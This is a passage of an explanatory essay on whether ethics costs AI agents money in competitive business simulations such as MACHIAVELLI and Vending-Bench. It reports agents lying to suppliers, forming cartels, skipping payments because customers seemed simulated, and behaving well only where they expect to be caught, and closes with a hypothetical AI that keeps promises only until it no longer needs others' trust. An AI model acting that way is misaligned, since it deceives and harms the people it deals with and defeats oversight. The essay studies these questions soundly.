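Comparing different models can't separate scruples from ability, because the models differ in both. Alexander Pan and colleagues came closer to doing so in 2023 with a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI. They collected 134 text adventure games in which the player chooses among written options, and used a language model to label the scenes for harms such as deception, injury and the pursuit of power. They gave each agent one score for achieving the games' goals and separate scores for the harm it did.

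Agents trained only to achieve their goals behaved less ethically than agents that chose at random. Pan and colleagues then gave language-model agents a moral instruction, and steered trained agents away from options that a second model judged harmful. Both changes reduced harm but usually lowered the agents' scores. They concluded that reward and ethical behaviour were in tension, but that agents could still be both competent and moral.

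This is better evidence than the vending results that scruples put an agent at a disadvantage, because the underlying agent stays the same. But the games' writers decided which choices would be rewarded, so we can't infer how often betrayal is profitable in business from a story in which betraying a friend wins the throne.

The same method would work in Vending-Bench. Andon Labs could run Grok 4.7 with its usual instructions, then again with an added rule against giving suppliers false prices. The difference in average balance would estimate what the rule costs. Separate runs with a rule about refunds would show whether honesty to suppliers costs more than fair treatment of customers. Since balances vary by thousands of dollars between runs, detecting a cost of a few hundred dollars would take many more than five runs.

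### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated businesses faced little punishment. In the July games, a model could report its rivals to management, but Inc. Russia notes that management never intervened. No court could fine a cartel, and nothing after the year ended affected the score.

The models also often knew that the customers weren't real. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because customers were part of the simulation. A person who lies in a bluffing game may be honest at work, so the models might behave better in a real business. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has shown that current AI models can do so reliably.

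According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported in July, five days before Andon Labs published its results, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models in the company's own tests. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model may be honest in most situations and still lie when a competitive game rewards lying.

AI managers in earlier experiments with real shops had a different problem: poor judgement hurt their profits much more than scruples did. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a shop in Anthropic's office whose AI manager lost money at first and let staff talk it into steep discounts. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes another AI-run kiosk, at the *Wall Street Journal*, that bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a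 live fish.

### When dishonesty stops paying

A longer horizon can reverse the advantage of lying. Suppose an honest business earns $200 a week and a dishonest one earns $240. Each week there is a 0.5 percent chance that suppliers discover the lies, after which nobody deals with the dishonest business again and it earns nothing. (These numbers are illustrations.)

| Length of the contest | Honest business earns | Dishonest business earns on average |
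|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $10,400 | $11,000 |
| 10 years | $104,000 | $44,500 |

The honest business overtakes the dishonest one after about a year and a half, so a one-year contest makes dishonesty look more profitable than it would be for a business that planned to last. If the weekly chance of discovery were 2 percent, the dishonest business would fall behind within the first year.

Reputation deters lying only if people share what they learn. A supplier that discovers a false quote can refuse to sell to the liar, but the liar can move to another supplier that hasn't heard about the lie. An AI system that could trade under a new name might escape its reputation. Reputation can also strengthen a cartel, because businesses prefer to collude with partners who keep their word. Customers then need a competition authority to protect them.

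To work, fines have to be large enough to make up for the cases nobody detects. If false quotes earn a business $1,000 and regulators catch one such business in ten, the fine has to be more than $10,000. That is more than Opus 5.5 had at the end of an average year, so it couldn't have paid. Regulators could instead fine the company that deployed the model, which would give that company a reason to supervise it.

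Punishment may also make an agent behave well only where it expects to be caught. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined to act unethically, it seemed to do so from fear of the consequences, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often gave ethical reasons. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs speculates that its limits depended on how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm the act did.

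An influence-only actor with a long horizon would have a strong reason to keep its promises while it needed other people's trust, so it might look as scrupulous as an honest actor for decades. But once it could hold its resources without anyone's cooperation, it would, like a vending agent on the last day of the year, have nothing to lose by breaking its word.
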